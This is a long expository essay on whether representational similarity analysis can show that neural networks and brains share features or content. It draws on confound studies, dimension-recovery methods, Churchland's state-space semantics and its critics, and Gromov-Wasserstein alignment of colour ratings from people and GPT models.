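Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of VGG-16, an image classification network, on ordinary photographs from ten categories, such as cats, ships and airplanes. They trained other copies on the same photographs with a confound added, a single changed pixel whose position revealed the category.

They tested each network with and without the pixel to check what it had learned. The ordinary network classified the photographs equally well either way. The pixel networks classified them perfectly with the pixel but performed close to chance without it.

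The researchers used a search program to choose the pixel positions. In one version, the distances between the ten positions correlated above 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between the ten categories, so if that network represented cats as close to dogs, the pixel for cats was close to the pixel for dogs. A network trained on these images matched the ordinary network about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. The similarity score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them. It was also low for all the pixel networks when the test images had no pixel.

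All these networks started from one trained on ordinary photographs, so they may have kept some of its features. But those features can't explain why the score depended on where the pixels were. In two further studies, the researchers trained the networks from scratch on the clues.

| Study | Compared with | Images | Clue to the category | How the researchers placed the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
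| Two networks | An ordinary network | 10 categories | One pixel | To match the network's own distances |
| Monkeys | Inferior temporal cortex of two macaques | 3,200 images in 8 categories | A patch of 5 × 5 pixels | To match the monkeys' distances |
| People | Human inferior temporal cortex | 910 images in 6 categories | One pixel | By hand, following the hierarchy of categories |

In the monkey and human studies, the network that relied on the clue matched the brain about as well as an ordinary network did.

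Unusually, only the networks in the monkey study saw the patches. The monkeys' responses came from an earlier experiment that used the same images without patches, so the patches were not a confound in stimuli that both systems shared. The researchers used the monkeys' similarity structure to decide where to place the patches, so a network that preserved the distances between patches was bound to reproduce some of that structure. The result shows that RSA can't distinguish such a network from an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that real photographs contain anything like the patches.

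To address this, the researchers in the human study placed the pixels without looking at the brain data. In one arrangement, they put the pixels for inanimate things near the top of the image, those for people near the bottom left and those for animals near the bottom right, and they kept the pixels for faces close together. They averaged the results over five such arrangements. When they placed the pixels at random instead, the match with the brain was significantly worse.

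Any feature that follows the same hierarchy could therefore produce a similar score, and many features probably follow it. A dog is more like a cat than like an airplane in shape, colour and texture, so a system that responded only to texture would still reproduce much of the similarity structure of one that responded only to shape.

### How common are such confounds?

The simulations show that systems relying on different features can have high similarity scores, but not how often this happens. Dujmović and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. They call mistakenly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score "not just possible but also probable", but they accept that their work can't establish whether second-order confounds are present in existing datasets or explain existing results. A later version of the work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity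 Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the datasets "likely" contain these confounds. That seems reasonable because many properties of natural objects vary together, but finding a particular confound in millions of pixels is hard.

The human study also used a fairly low standard, since it required the network to match the brain only as well as an ordinary network does, rather than reach the noise ceiling. A network that has learned six pixel positions should have little basis for telling one face from another, so it would probably score poorly on a test with only faces. It can still score well on a varied set of images because the pixels mimic the broad categories, which can be enough, as the results for sketches suggested.

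Different features do not always mean different contents. One birdwatcher may recognise robins by their song and another by their red breasts, and both can represent the bird as a robin. Each also knows other things about robins and could use them to correct a mistake. The pixel networks had no such knowledge. If someone put the cat pixel on a photograph of a ship, a pixel network would presumably classify it as a cat, while a person would still see a ship. It is hard to see what would make that network's state represent cats rather than a pixel in a certain place, apart from the label its trainers chose.

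### Should models predict responses or explain experiments?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue more broadly against inferring similarity from good predictions. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock without containing gears. They distinguish "prediction-based" experiments, in which researchers score a model on how well it predicts responses to a large and varied set of images, from controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of the images to test a hypothesis.

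The main target of this criticism is Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour in primates. One of its behavioural studies was originally a controlled experiment that compared, for example, how well networks and people recognise objects in photographs and in line drawings, to find out how much each relies on shape. Brain-Score averages the results across the study's 17 manipulations, so a network that fails on line drawings can make up for it on the others, and the ranking won't show why it failed.

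Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". This claim depends on which perceptual effects networks show and how many of them we expect a model to reproduce.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran an experiment using one of the Brain-Score datasets, which recorded monkeys' neural responses to objects from eight categories on random backgrounds. The dataset included images of the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, so they could show a network either the image the monkey had seen or a version with another background. They first fitted a linear regression that predicted the neurons' responses from the network's activations, then tested it on 168 pairs of images. For all four networks, the regression explained less than half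 as much of the variation in the neurons' responses when the backgrounds differed.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the score as a measure of object recognition, since much of it came from the backgrounds. But it does not show that the networks and the monkeys rely on different features. If the monkeys' neurons had ignored the backgrounds, showing the network a different random background should not have lowered the score. The drop implies that the neurons responded to the backgrounds too. So the networks and the monkeys' brains both carried information about the backgrounds, and may have represented some of the same things about them.

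*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues with replies from other researchers. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failures of particular networks do not refute the approach. Bradley Love and Robert Mok objected that checking models against a list of laboratory findings neglects the most basic test, whether a model can do the task at all. James DiCarlo and colleagues complained that the critics had no better model to offer, and said the Brain-Score community was adding new comparisons between models and people.

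These are good reasons to keep using networks to study vision, but they don't justify inferring shared features from a high score. Even the best available model can recognise a thousand kinds of object by their texture.

### Images on which models disagree

Ordinary photographs often can't show which of two models agrees better with people, because the models give the same answer for most of them. If models A and B agree on 95 of 100 images, and people agree with A on all 100, B will match people on 95%. If researchers assemble 100 images on which the models disagree, and people still agree with A, A will score 100% and B will score 0%.

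In 2020, Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced "controversial stimuli", images that a computer adjusts until two networks classify them differently. People then judge what the images show. In tests with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, none of the networks fully explained people's judgments. Dujmović and colleagues, who are critics of RSA, also recommend using controversial stimuli to compare similarity structures, a remedy that some of RSA's developers support.

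Researchers can also separate hypotheses by choosing photographs carefully. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues, in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, paired six animals with the places where they usually live, such as polar bears with ice and gorillas with jungle. They compared two hypotheses about how a system might arrange the images:

- All the animals are alike, and so are all the scenes.
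- Each animal is most like its own habitat.

The two hypotheses predict dissimilarity tables that are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.05), so a system can't score well on one just because it fits the other. The animals appeared on neutral backgrounds, so that pictures of polar bears contained no ice. Polar bears and gorillas have similar bodies but live in different places, so body shape could not explain a match between an animal and its habitat.

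Nineteen people looked at the images in an fMRI scanner and indicated how likely each one was to occur with the previous one. Their visual areas mostly separated animals from scenes. Only frontal and parietal areas reflected the link between an animal and its habitat. This effect was weak, and the task may have encouraged it by asking about that link. Four image classifiers showed a similar progression from early to late layers. Their late layers represented animals as similar to their habitats, much as people do when they judge which things occur together.

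However, the networks seem to have reached this arrangement differently. How strongly they linked animals with habitats depended on how often the two had appeared together in their training images. A classifier can label photographs of polar bears without separating the bear from the ice, since either is a good clue to the label. The bear and the ice may therefore be close together because both are evidence for "polar bear", while a person knows that the bear is an animal and lives on the ice.

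Bracci and colleagues used neutral backgrounds to remove a confound from the test images, but the networks had already learned from photographs that contained it. Controlled test images can show which similarities a system has, but explaining why it has them sometimes requires knowing its training history or running further experiments.

### Recovering dimensions from choices

Another approach is to work backwards from similarities to the properties that might explain them. Researchers have done this with odd-one-out choices, using a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives every object a score of zero or more on each of a set of dimensions. As with a network's unweighted activations, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. Suppose that there are two dimensions, which we might call "animal" and "round":

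| Object | Animal | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 2 |
| Curled-up hedgehog | 1 | 1 |

The hedgehog has a similarity of 2 to both the dog and the ball, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The formula that Muttenthaler's group used for its teacher model turns these similarities into probabilities. People should pick the ball as the odd one out 47% of the time, the dog 47% of the time, and the hedgehog 6% of the time.

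The computer receives only the choices, with no information about categories such as animals. It starts by giving each object random scores on many dimensions, then adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes scores towards zero. Finally, it removes dimensions on which every object ends up near zero.

The ban on negative scores makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Without it, we could rotate the three points by 45° and get the scores (1.4, 1.4) for the dog, (−1.4, 1.4) for the ball and (0, 1.4) for the hedgehog. The similarities would stay the same, but neither column would correspond to being an animal or being round. In this example, any rotation that does more than swap the columns or change their signs gives some object a negative score, so the ban leaves only the original two dimensions.

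This works only because the dog scores zero on roundness and the ball scores zero on being an animal. If the only objects were the dog and the ball, with scores of (2, 1) and (1, 2), we could rotate them by up to about 27° in either direction without producing a negative score. Many sets of dimensions would then fit the choices. So the method works best when some objects score above zero on only one dimension.

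### A method for any table of similarities

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, extend the idea from odd-one-out choices to any table of similarities, including tables that come from brain recordings or a network's activations. Their method, SRF, looks for a table of scores X, with a row for each object and a column for each dimension, such that

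S ≈ XXᵀ, with no negative numbers in X

Here S is the table of similarities. The method hides some similarities, fits X to the rest, and picks the number of dimensions that best predicts the hidden ones. It can also handle tables with many missing entries.

When Mahner and colleagues generated artificial tables from known dimensions, SRF recovered the dimensions accurately if each object belonged to only a few of them. It did worse when most objects scored on many dimensions. On real data, which included Peterson and colleagues' ratings of animals, recordings from monkeys and activations from CLIP, it found between 2 and 268 dimensions. For the datasets without many gaps, these typically accounted for about 88% of the variation in similarity. Much the same dimensions reappeared when the researchers ran the method 30 times from random starting points, so they are unlikely to be accidents of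 the fitting. However, this doesn't show whether the brain or the network uses them.

SRF also detects some properties that RSA misses. To test with RSA whether a region represents animacy, researchers correlate a table based on animacy alone with the region's whole table, which also reflects everything else the region responds to. If four independent properties contribute equally to the whole table, each will correlate with it at only 0.5, even without noise. SRF separates the dimensions before testing the hypothesis against the best-fitting one. In simulations, it detected the true properties at noise levels where RSA often failed, and its advantage was largest for properties that contribute little to overall similarity.

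By the same arithmetic, a model can get a high RSA score even if it and people rely on partly different features. Suppose people's similarity judgments depend equally on four independent properties, and a model uses three of them but replaces the fourth with something people ignore. The model's similarities will still correlate with people's at 0.75. Most of the correlations between models and people in earlier sections were no higher than that.

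### Visual and semantic dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner, Martin Hebart and colleagues compared people with an image classifier by deriving dimensions in the same way from the odd-one-out choices of each. They based the network's choices on its activations. Some of the network's dimensions were visual, such as texture or colour, and others were semantic, such as kinds of object. Visual dimensions clearly dominated in the network but not in people.

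So the classifier agreed with people on many choices while relying on a different mixture of properties. This is better evidence about ordinary networks than the pixel simulations, because nobody had planted a clue in the images. Muttenthaler's group similarly found that one classifier put lizards close to plants with similar colours and textures.

Models that learn from text seem closer to people. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, which analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects. The judgments came from people and from two models that are now long out of date, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which takes both images and text. Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions for each of the three. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, with some related to animals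 and others to fine-grained patterns. They aligned well with the human dimensions, and they also aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and to places.

Ramidi and Scharp count this among the evidence that independently trained systems come to share one underlying geometry, but a language model isn't independent of human similarity judgments. It learned from text in which people describe dogs and wolves in similar terms, and could have picked up much of the human arrangement that way. Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that the shared structure may reflect the conditions under which people produced the data, or the algorithms that turn data into lists of numbers. Methods such as SPoSE also fit sparse, positive dimensions to every system, which may make two systems appear more alike in form than they are.

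### What does a shared label show?

Each dimension is a column of numbers without a name, so researchers usually name it by looking at the objects that score highest on it. If these are a dog, a cat and a horse, they might call the dimension "animal", but "furry" or "four-legged" would fit just as well. They could therefore give a person's dimension and a network's dimension the same name even though one reflects being an animal and the other reflects fur.

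Correlating the two sets of scores may not reveal the difference. For example, a set of 100 objects might include 30 animals. All but three of the animals are furry, and so are two other objects, a fur coat and a teddy bear. Being an animal then correlates with being furry at 0.88, because the two properties differ on only five objects, and those five are the ones to check. If the network's dimension gives a high score to the fur coat and a low one to a snake, it is probably not about animals.

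When Mahner, Hebart and colleagues examined the classifier's dimensions on their own, including by running experiments on the classifier, the dimensions seemed to have consistent interpretations. But comparing them directly with people's dimensions revealed substantial differences in how people and the classifier process images.

ChatGPT-3.5 is an even clearer case. It works with text alone, so its "animal" dimension can't be responding to fur or eyes in a picture of a dog. People who see photographs and a model that reads words may both represent dogs as animals, as the two birdwatchers both represent robins. If so, they share that content without sharing the visual features that lead people to it. A shared label is therefore weak evidence of shared visual features. Whether it is good evidence of shared content depends on how the dimension responds to objects like the snake and the fur coat.

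### Controls for rival explanations

A high score counts against a rival explanation only if the rival predicts a low one. The cheapest control is to work out how well the rival does on the same images. Suppose a model correlates with people at 0.6, similarity of texture correlates with people at 0.5, and the model correlates with texture at 0.8. The partial correlation measures how well the model matches people once we have removed what texture can explain:

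(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.38

About two-thirds of the original correlation remains in this case. The correction removes only confounds that the researchers have thought of and can measure, and Dujmović and colleagues doubt that any statistical correction can remove the unknown ones in natural photographs.

Changing the images is a stronger test, provided that both the people and the model are shown the changed images. To find out whether a network groups leopards with tigers because of their coats, researchers could give the leopards plain, sand-coloured coats and repeat the comparison. If the leopards become less similar to the tigers for the network but not for people, the original agreement depended on different features. If the similarity changes by about the same amount for both, and the two also agree when the researchers change the shape or the background, it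 is hard to argue that the network relies only on coats. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of image sets, because a match that comes from a confound is likely to disappear in image sets without that confound.

Researchers should also check that their procedure can identify the right model when they know which one it is. In a model recovery test, they generate artificial choices from one model, score all the candidate models on those choices, and see whether the one that produced them scores highest. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports such a test for odd-one-out choices. Even with millions of triplets, the procedure picked the right model less than 80% of the time. When the choices come from people, there may be no right model among the candidates.

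## Can sameness of content be defined by similarity structure?

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept's content is its position among other concepts in a space of activations, a view that became known as state-space semantics. If he is right, two systems with matching similarity structures share the same content. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody could compare positions in two people's spaces without already knowing which of their contents were the same. Measuring the distances between activations solves this problem, but it doesn't show that states in matching positions have the same content.

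### Content as position

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes one of Churchland's main examples, a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell helped build. The network learned from 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. After training, faces produced activations in one region of the hidden layer's activation space, and other scenes produced activations in another. (The hidden layer is the layer between input and output.) Within the face region, men's faces lay apart from women's. Churchland called the average position of each group its prototype. A point halfway between the male and female prototypes stood for a face of ambiguous gender.

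The theory could explain how different brains share thoughts. No two people have the same neurons with the same connections, so if each content belonged to a particular pattern of firing, hardly any two people would share one. But two brains with different neurons could still arrange their concepts alike. The theory also fitted some findings in psychology. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) note in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that different people tend to agree on how similar things are, and that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. Both findings make sense if related concepts lie close together, in much the same arrangement, in everyone's head.

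### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

In Churchland's early work, a position got its meaning from the axes of the space. A colour, for example, was a point in a space whose axes stood for different ranges of wavelength. Fodor and Lepore's objection to this version runs roughly as follows:

1. Two people's concepts have the same content only if they occupy the same position in the same space.
2. Two people have the same space only if their spaces have the same dimensions.
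3. Each dimension stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, so two dimensions are the same only if they have the same content.
4. So the theory can't say when two concepts have the same content unless something else has already settled when two dimensions do.

The third premise matters because the choice of dimensions determines which things are close together. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that if we replaced the dimension of nose width with body weight, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike.

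Churchland could say that a dimension gets its content from its causes, so that it stands for redness because red things activate it. Fodor and Lepore reply that the concept of a dog could then get its content from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain its content. Churchland could restrict the causal account to sensory properties and build every other concept out of them, but Fodor and Lepore find it deeply implausible that all concepts consist of sensory properties.

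They also argue that differences in background belief would change the positions of people's concepts. Suppose one person thinks of objects only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another uses the same three dimensions plus animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. On the three shared dimensions, both people place rock at a distance of 1 from brick and 4 from turtle. If the second person rates animacy at 0 for bricks, 6 for turtles and 9 for rocks, then across all four dimensions rock is 9.1 from brick but only 5 from turtle, so the nearest neighbour of "rock" becomes "turtle". Since this person has a view about how animate everything is, the extra dimension could change the distance between any two concepts.

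Any two people differ in some of their beliefs. If every such difference changes the content of all their thoughts, no two people ever mean the same thing, and it is hard to explain how they communicate or learn a language from each other.

### Comparing distances without matching dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but deny that this prevents comparison. On their view, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. Similarly, someone can check that two maps show the same arrangement of towns without knowing which way is north on either. We can therefore drop the second premise.

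Their method is effectively RSA, using straight-line distances between activations and an ordinary correlation. According to Kieval, the 2008 paper that introduced RSA cites a later version of their work as an inspiration. Like RSA, their method takes the pairing of activations with stimuli as given.

They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, each network had three hidden units and received the samples in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sense organs of different species:

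| Encoding | What the network received for each sample | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Light reflected at 12 wavelengths, as numbers from 0 to 1 | 12 |
| Binary | The same 12 readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | The same 12 readings, each spread over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, starting from different random weights, and compared the 196,251 distances in one network with those in another. The correlation was always above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. Between networks with different encodings, it was above 0.8 unless one used the sequential encoding, in which case it was somewhat lower.

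The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the real encoding (now with 61 wavelengths) and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding but different numbers of hidden units correlated at 0.93 on average. Distances in the hidden layers correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs.

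These results show convincingly that networks of different sizes can arrive at nearly the same similarity structure. The evidence about different senses is weaker. Three of the four encodings carried the same readings of light, and their similarity structures were already alike before any training. The real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding differed greatly from the others, and in the second experiment, networks using it correlated at about 0.3 with networks using the real encoding. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it by training the networks for longer.

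### Churchland's answer of 1998

Churchland called this work a "decisive answer" to the challenge. By then he had given up the idea that the axes carry meaning. His 1998 paper *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* describes two imaginary networks that sort faces into four families. In each network's space, lines joining the four prototypes form a solid. If one solid can be rotated and shifted to match the other, the networks represent the families alike, even if their individual units respond to different things.

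Townsend reports that Churchland also proposed his own measure of how well two such shapes match. If AB is the length of an edge in one network and A′B′ the length of the corresponding edge in the other, then

Similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

This measure and the correlation can disagree, even for a triangle. Suppose that the distances between three prototypes are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network:

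| Distances in the second network | Correlation | Churchland's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 1 | 0.44 |

The second row shows a larger triangle of the same shape, which scores lower on Churchland's measure because of its size. The last triangle has a different shape, with three nearly equal sides. The correlation is still perfect because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't affect it. So a correlation of 1 does not guarantee that two networks have the same distance relations, even allowing for scale. Townsend compared the two measures and preferred the correlation. But someone who says that content *is* relative position needs to say which differences in position are differences in content, and the two measures give different answers.

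### Networks that agree overall but not on the categories

Townsend extended the method to find out where the agreement between networks comes from. He trained networks to recognise ten people from 80 photographs, eight of each person with different expressions. He then correlated three sets of distances: between all the photographs, between the prototypes for the ten people, and between photographs of the same person.

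| Distances compared | Networks with 80 hidden units | Networks with 5 to 25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Prototypes for each person | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same person | 0.66 | Below 0.1 |

The smaller networks also recognised people accurately, and by Laakso and Cottrell's original method they look very similar to one another. Yet their representations hardly matched in which people were alike. The smaller networks gave similar results on a second set of photographs, of 15 people, with 0.74 for all photographs and 0.07 for the prototypes.

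Clustering photographs by person can by itself produce a correlation as high as 0.83. Of the 3,160 pairs that 80 photographs form, 280 show the same person twice. Suppose two networks each place all the photographs of any one person at a single point, and their distances between different people average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Even if those distances are unrelated in the two networks, the full lists of 3,160 distances will correlate at about 0.84, because both contain zeros for the same 280 pairs.

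This is awkward for state-space semantics, because if a concept's content is its position relative to the others, the smaller networks shared almost no contents, although they could all tell the same ten people apart. Churchland could accept this and say that the networks attached the same labels to different contents. But then the original measure, which Laakso and Cottrell call "a robust criterion of content similarity", would be wrong about these networks. Townsend discusses an alternative from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which each cluster of activations has a content that doesn't depend on how the clusters are arranged. On Shea's view the smaller networks can share contents, but relative position no longer defines those contents.

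### Common training or common content?

Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland confuses semantic space, whose dimensions are properties that things can have, with neural space, whose dimensions are the activity of individual neurons. Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces. In Fodor and Lepore's view, this work addresses how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, which has no more to do with meaning than how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers.

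The charge of confusion seems unfair, since Churchland's theory is that relative position in a neural space provides the content, so there need not be a separate semantic space with its own dimensions. But Fodor and Lepore are right that this theory needs an argument. The colour experiments can't provide one, because Laakso and Cottrell show that the distances match but assume from the start that matching distances mean matching contents.

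The networks' shared training could explain that match, regardless of what the networks represent. They all learned the same five labels for the same samples, and training tends to push samples with the same label together and samples with different labels apart.

The sequential networks received no information about light. The list happened to be in order of colour, with the 115 reds first and the 120 yellows next, so a network could learn to classify a sample as red because its number was low. If someone replaced the red sample at number 050 with a blue one, a network that received the light could classify the new sample as blue, but a sequential network would still receive 050 and classify it as red. As with the networks that classified photographs by a single pixel, little besides the trainers' label suggests that a sequential network's state represents the category. Yet in the first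 experiment the sequential networks' similarity structures correlated with those of the networks that received light, though less strongly than the structures of the networks that received light correlated with one another.

Shared training doesn't rule out shared content. The two surveyors' shared history explained both why their tables matched and why the tables were about the same towns.

Similarity structure can be quite specific evidence of content. Townsend trained networks on the same colour samples to classify either hue, lightness or saturation. The similarity structures of networks with the same task correlated at 0.78 to 0.96, while those of networks with different tasks correlated at 0.07 to 0.57. The hue networks also placed the hues roughly in a circle, as people do, although their training did not specify which hues were neighbours. In the five-hue networks, the distances between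 prototypes correlated at 0.89 with those on an ideal circle. Much of this arrangement may have come from the light itself, since the average inputs for the five hues were already arranged similarly (a correlation of 0.76 with the hidden layer).

The distance method compares two spaces without first matching their dimensions, so it defeats the second premise of Fodor and Lepore's argument. But it does not support Churchland's claim that matching positions are enough for matching contents.

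### Two people's grandmothers

The problem of background belief also remains. James Garson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks), credits a version of it to the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows helps to define a concept, their activations for "grandmother" will relate very differently to their other activations, and the measured similarity will be low. Garson considers this a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by relations among brain states, and leaves it to future research.

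Among 100 concepts there are 4,950 distances, and only 99 involve "grandmother". Two people could disagree about all 99, and their whole similarity spaces could still correlate highly. We could correlate those 99 distances alone, but each is a distance to another concept, such as "kind" or "old", about which the two people may also differ.

Laakso and Cottrell avoided this difficulty by using colour samples, which they could present to every network. But no single stimulus calls up the concept of Nebraska or of a grandmother the way a colour sample calls up a colour. Calvo Garzón also objected that the method works only for systems that have received identical inputs, while people learn the same concepts from different examples. Townsend answers that we can compare prototypes instead, since an average of one person's examples can correspond to an average of another's. He compared networks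 that had learned five hues from 627 samples with networks that had learned ten hues from 1,269 samples and a finer encoding. The distances between prototypes of the five shared hues correlated at 0.90.

This shows that two systems need not have had the same training set. But Townsend knew which prototypes to pair because both groups of networks had learned labels such as "red". To compare two people's concepts of a grandmother, we would first have to decide which cluster in each brain is that concept, which is close to the question the theory was supposed to answer.

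### Similar content and the same content

Even if distances did measure similarity of content, Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity could replace sameness. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. A person who wants a diamond has no reason to buy an imitation, however good it is. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, and perception is partly for telling them apart.

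If A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A has the same content as C. Correlations below 1 are not always transitive in this way. If two systems counted as sharing content whenever their distances correlated at 0.8 or more, A could share content with B, and B with C, without A sharing content with C.

Fodor and Lepore expect Churchland to reply that he is not trying to explain truth or translation in the traditional way, and compare this reply to selling "a pig in a poke". Garson confirms that most connectionists who favour similarity reject many of the traditional assumptions, but adds that similarity alone may be unable to determine what a word refers to.

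We can make sense of degrees of shared content in a less radical way. Suppose that one person draws the line between blue and green at a wavelength of 490 nanometres and another draws it at 495. Each person's judgment that a light is blue is right or wrong by that person's own standard. The two contents are very similar but not identical, because the judgments have different accuracy conditions only for lights between 490 and 495 nanometres. Overlap of this kind won't work for every concept, since, as Fodor and Lepore observe, male and female college seniors are similar groups with no members in common. But the colour example shows that contents can be partly shared even though each has exact accuracy conditions. To measure the overlap, however, we need to know where each person draws the line, and we can't work that out from the distances among that person's activations alone.

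## Can one similarity structure fit several subject matters?

The same pattern of similarities can fit many subject matters, because a pattern of relations doesn't specify which things stand in those relations. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell's account of what we can know about the physical world. The objection also applies to any theory on which structure alone determines content.

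### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our own perceptions. For example, we can't know what the physical causes of high and low notes are like in themselves, but we can infer that they form a series corresponding to the series of pitches. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that someone who knew only the structure of that world would know almost nothing about it.

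Newman defines two collections as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a given relation holds between two members of the first exactly when some corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance.

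The difficulty is that logicians count any set of pairs as a relation. Take a collection A with some structure, and any other collection B with the same number of members. Pair the members however we like, and define a relation that holds between two members of B exactly when it holds between their partners in A. B then has A's structure. The same trick works for distances. If *d* is the distance in A and *f* is the pairing, we simply define

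d′(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

For example, we can give Mars, Venus and Saturn the same three distances that the leopard, tiger and teapot had in the invented three-unit layer. If states represented whatever shared their structure, the leopard state would represent Mars as much as it represents leopards. A structure rules out only collections of the wrong size, which is why *Is Structure Not Enough* says that Russell's view leaves only the number of things for us to discover by observation.

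Newman accepted that a claim about structure is informative if it concerns a relation specified in advance. RSA meets this condition because researchers choose a distance between activations and ask people for a particular kind of judgment. A high score is therefore a real finding about the two systems. But neither table specifies a relation among the things the systems represent, so Newman's objection still applies to anyone who infers content from the tables alone.

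### When the wrong pairing fits better

Even between two measured tables, structure can favour the wrong pairing. In the example with a dog, a wolf, a car and a van, swapping the model's animals with its vehicles raised the rank correlation from 0.89 to 1, because both columns of numbers then rise together:

| Human pair | Human dissimilarity | Model pair | Model distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | Car and van | 0.10 |
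| Car and van | 3 | Dog and wolf | 0.20 |
| Wolf and van | 7 | Van and wolf | 0.70 |
| Dog and car | 7.5 | Car and dog | 0.75 |
| Dog and van | 8 | Car and wolf | 0.78 |
| Wolf and car | 8.5 | Van and dog | 0.80 |

RSA avoids this mistake only because the researchers know that the same photograph of a dog produced both the person's response and the model's. They pair the two responses by their common cause rather than by how similar each is to other responses, even though similarity structure was supposed to determine the pairing.

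### Irregular structures

Defenders of structure can answer that four images are too few and too neatly arranged. The images form two close pairs that lie far apart, so swapping the pairs changes little. Irregular structures are harder to match up incorrectly. An equilateral triangle fits onto itself in six ways, but a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 does so in only one. With 93 items there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, but to fit, a pairing has to match all 4,278 distances between items, and it would be surprising if many did so closely.

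Researchers can test this by hiding the labels and searching for the best pairing. One method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

summed over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Here Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of items *i* and *j* in one system, D′ₖₗ is that of items *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* that the method assigns to item *k*. The cost is high when the method matches a close pair with a distant one. For one-to-one pairings, it is proportional to the total squared difference between matched distances. In the four-image example, if we divide the human ratings by 10 to put them on the model's scale, this total is 0.045 for the correct pairing and 0.023 for the swapped one, which is the lowest of all 24.

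### Ninety-three colours

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to colour. It used ratings of how different pairs of 93 colours look, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. The researchers also had two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both since superseded), rate the same pairs. The models were given the colours only as hex codes, which specify a colour's red, green and blue components. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces. RGB uses those three components directly, while LAB is designed to make distances reflect perceived differences.

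A computer can't try 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, so the researchers ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch between the two similarity structures. They looked at the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the method had paired with themselves. The table compares each source with the people who had typical colour vision.

| Source of the similarities | Rank correlation with labels | Colours matched without labels |
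|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
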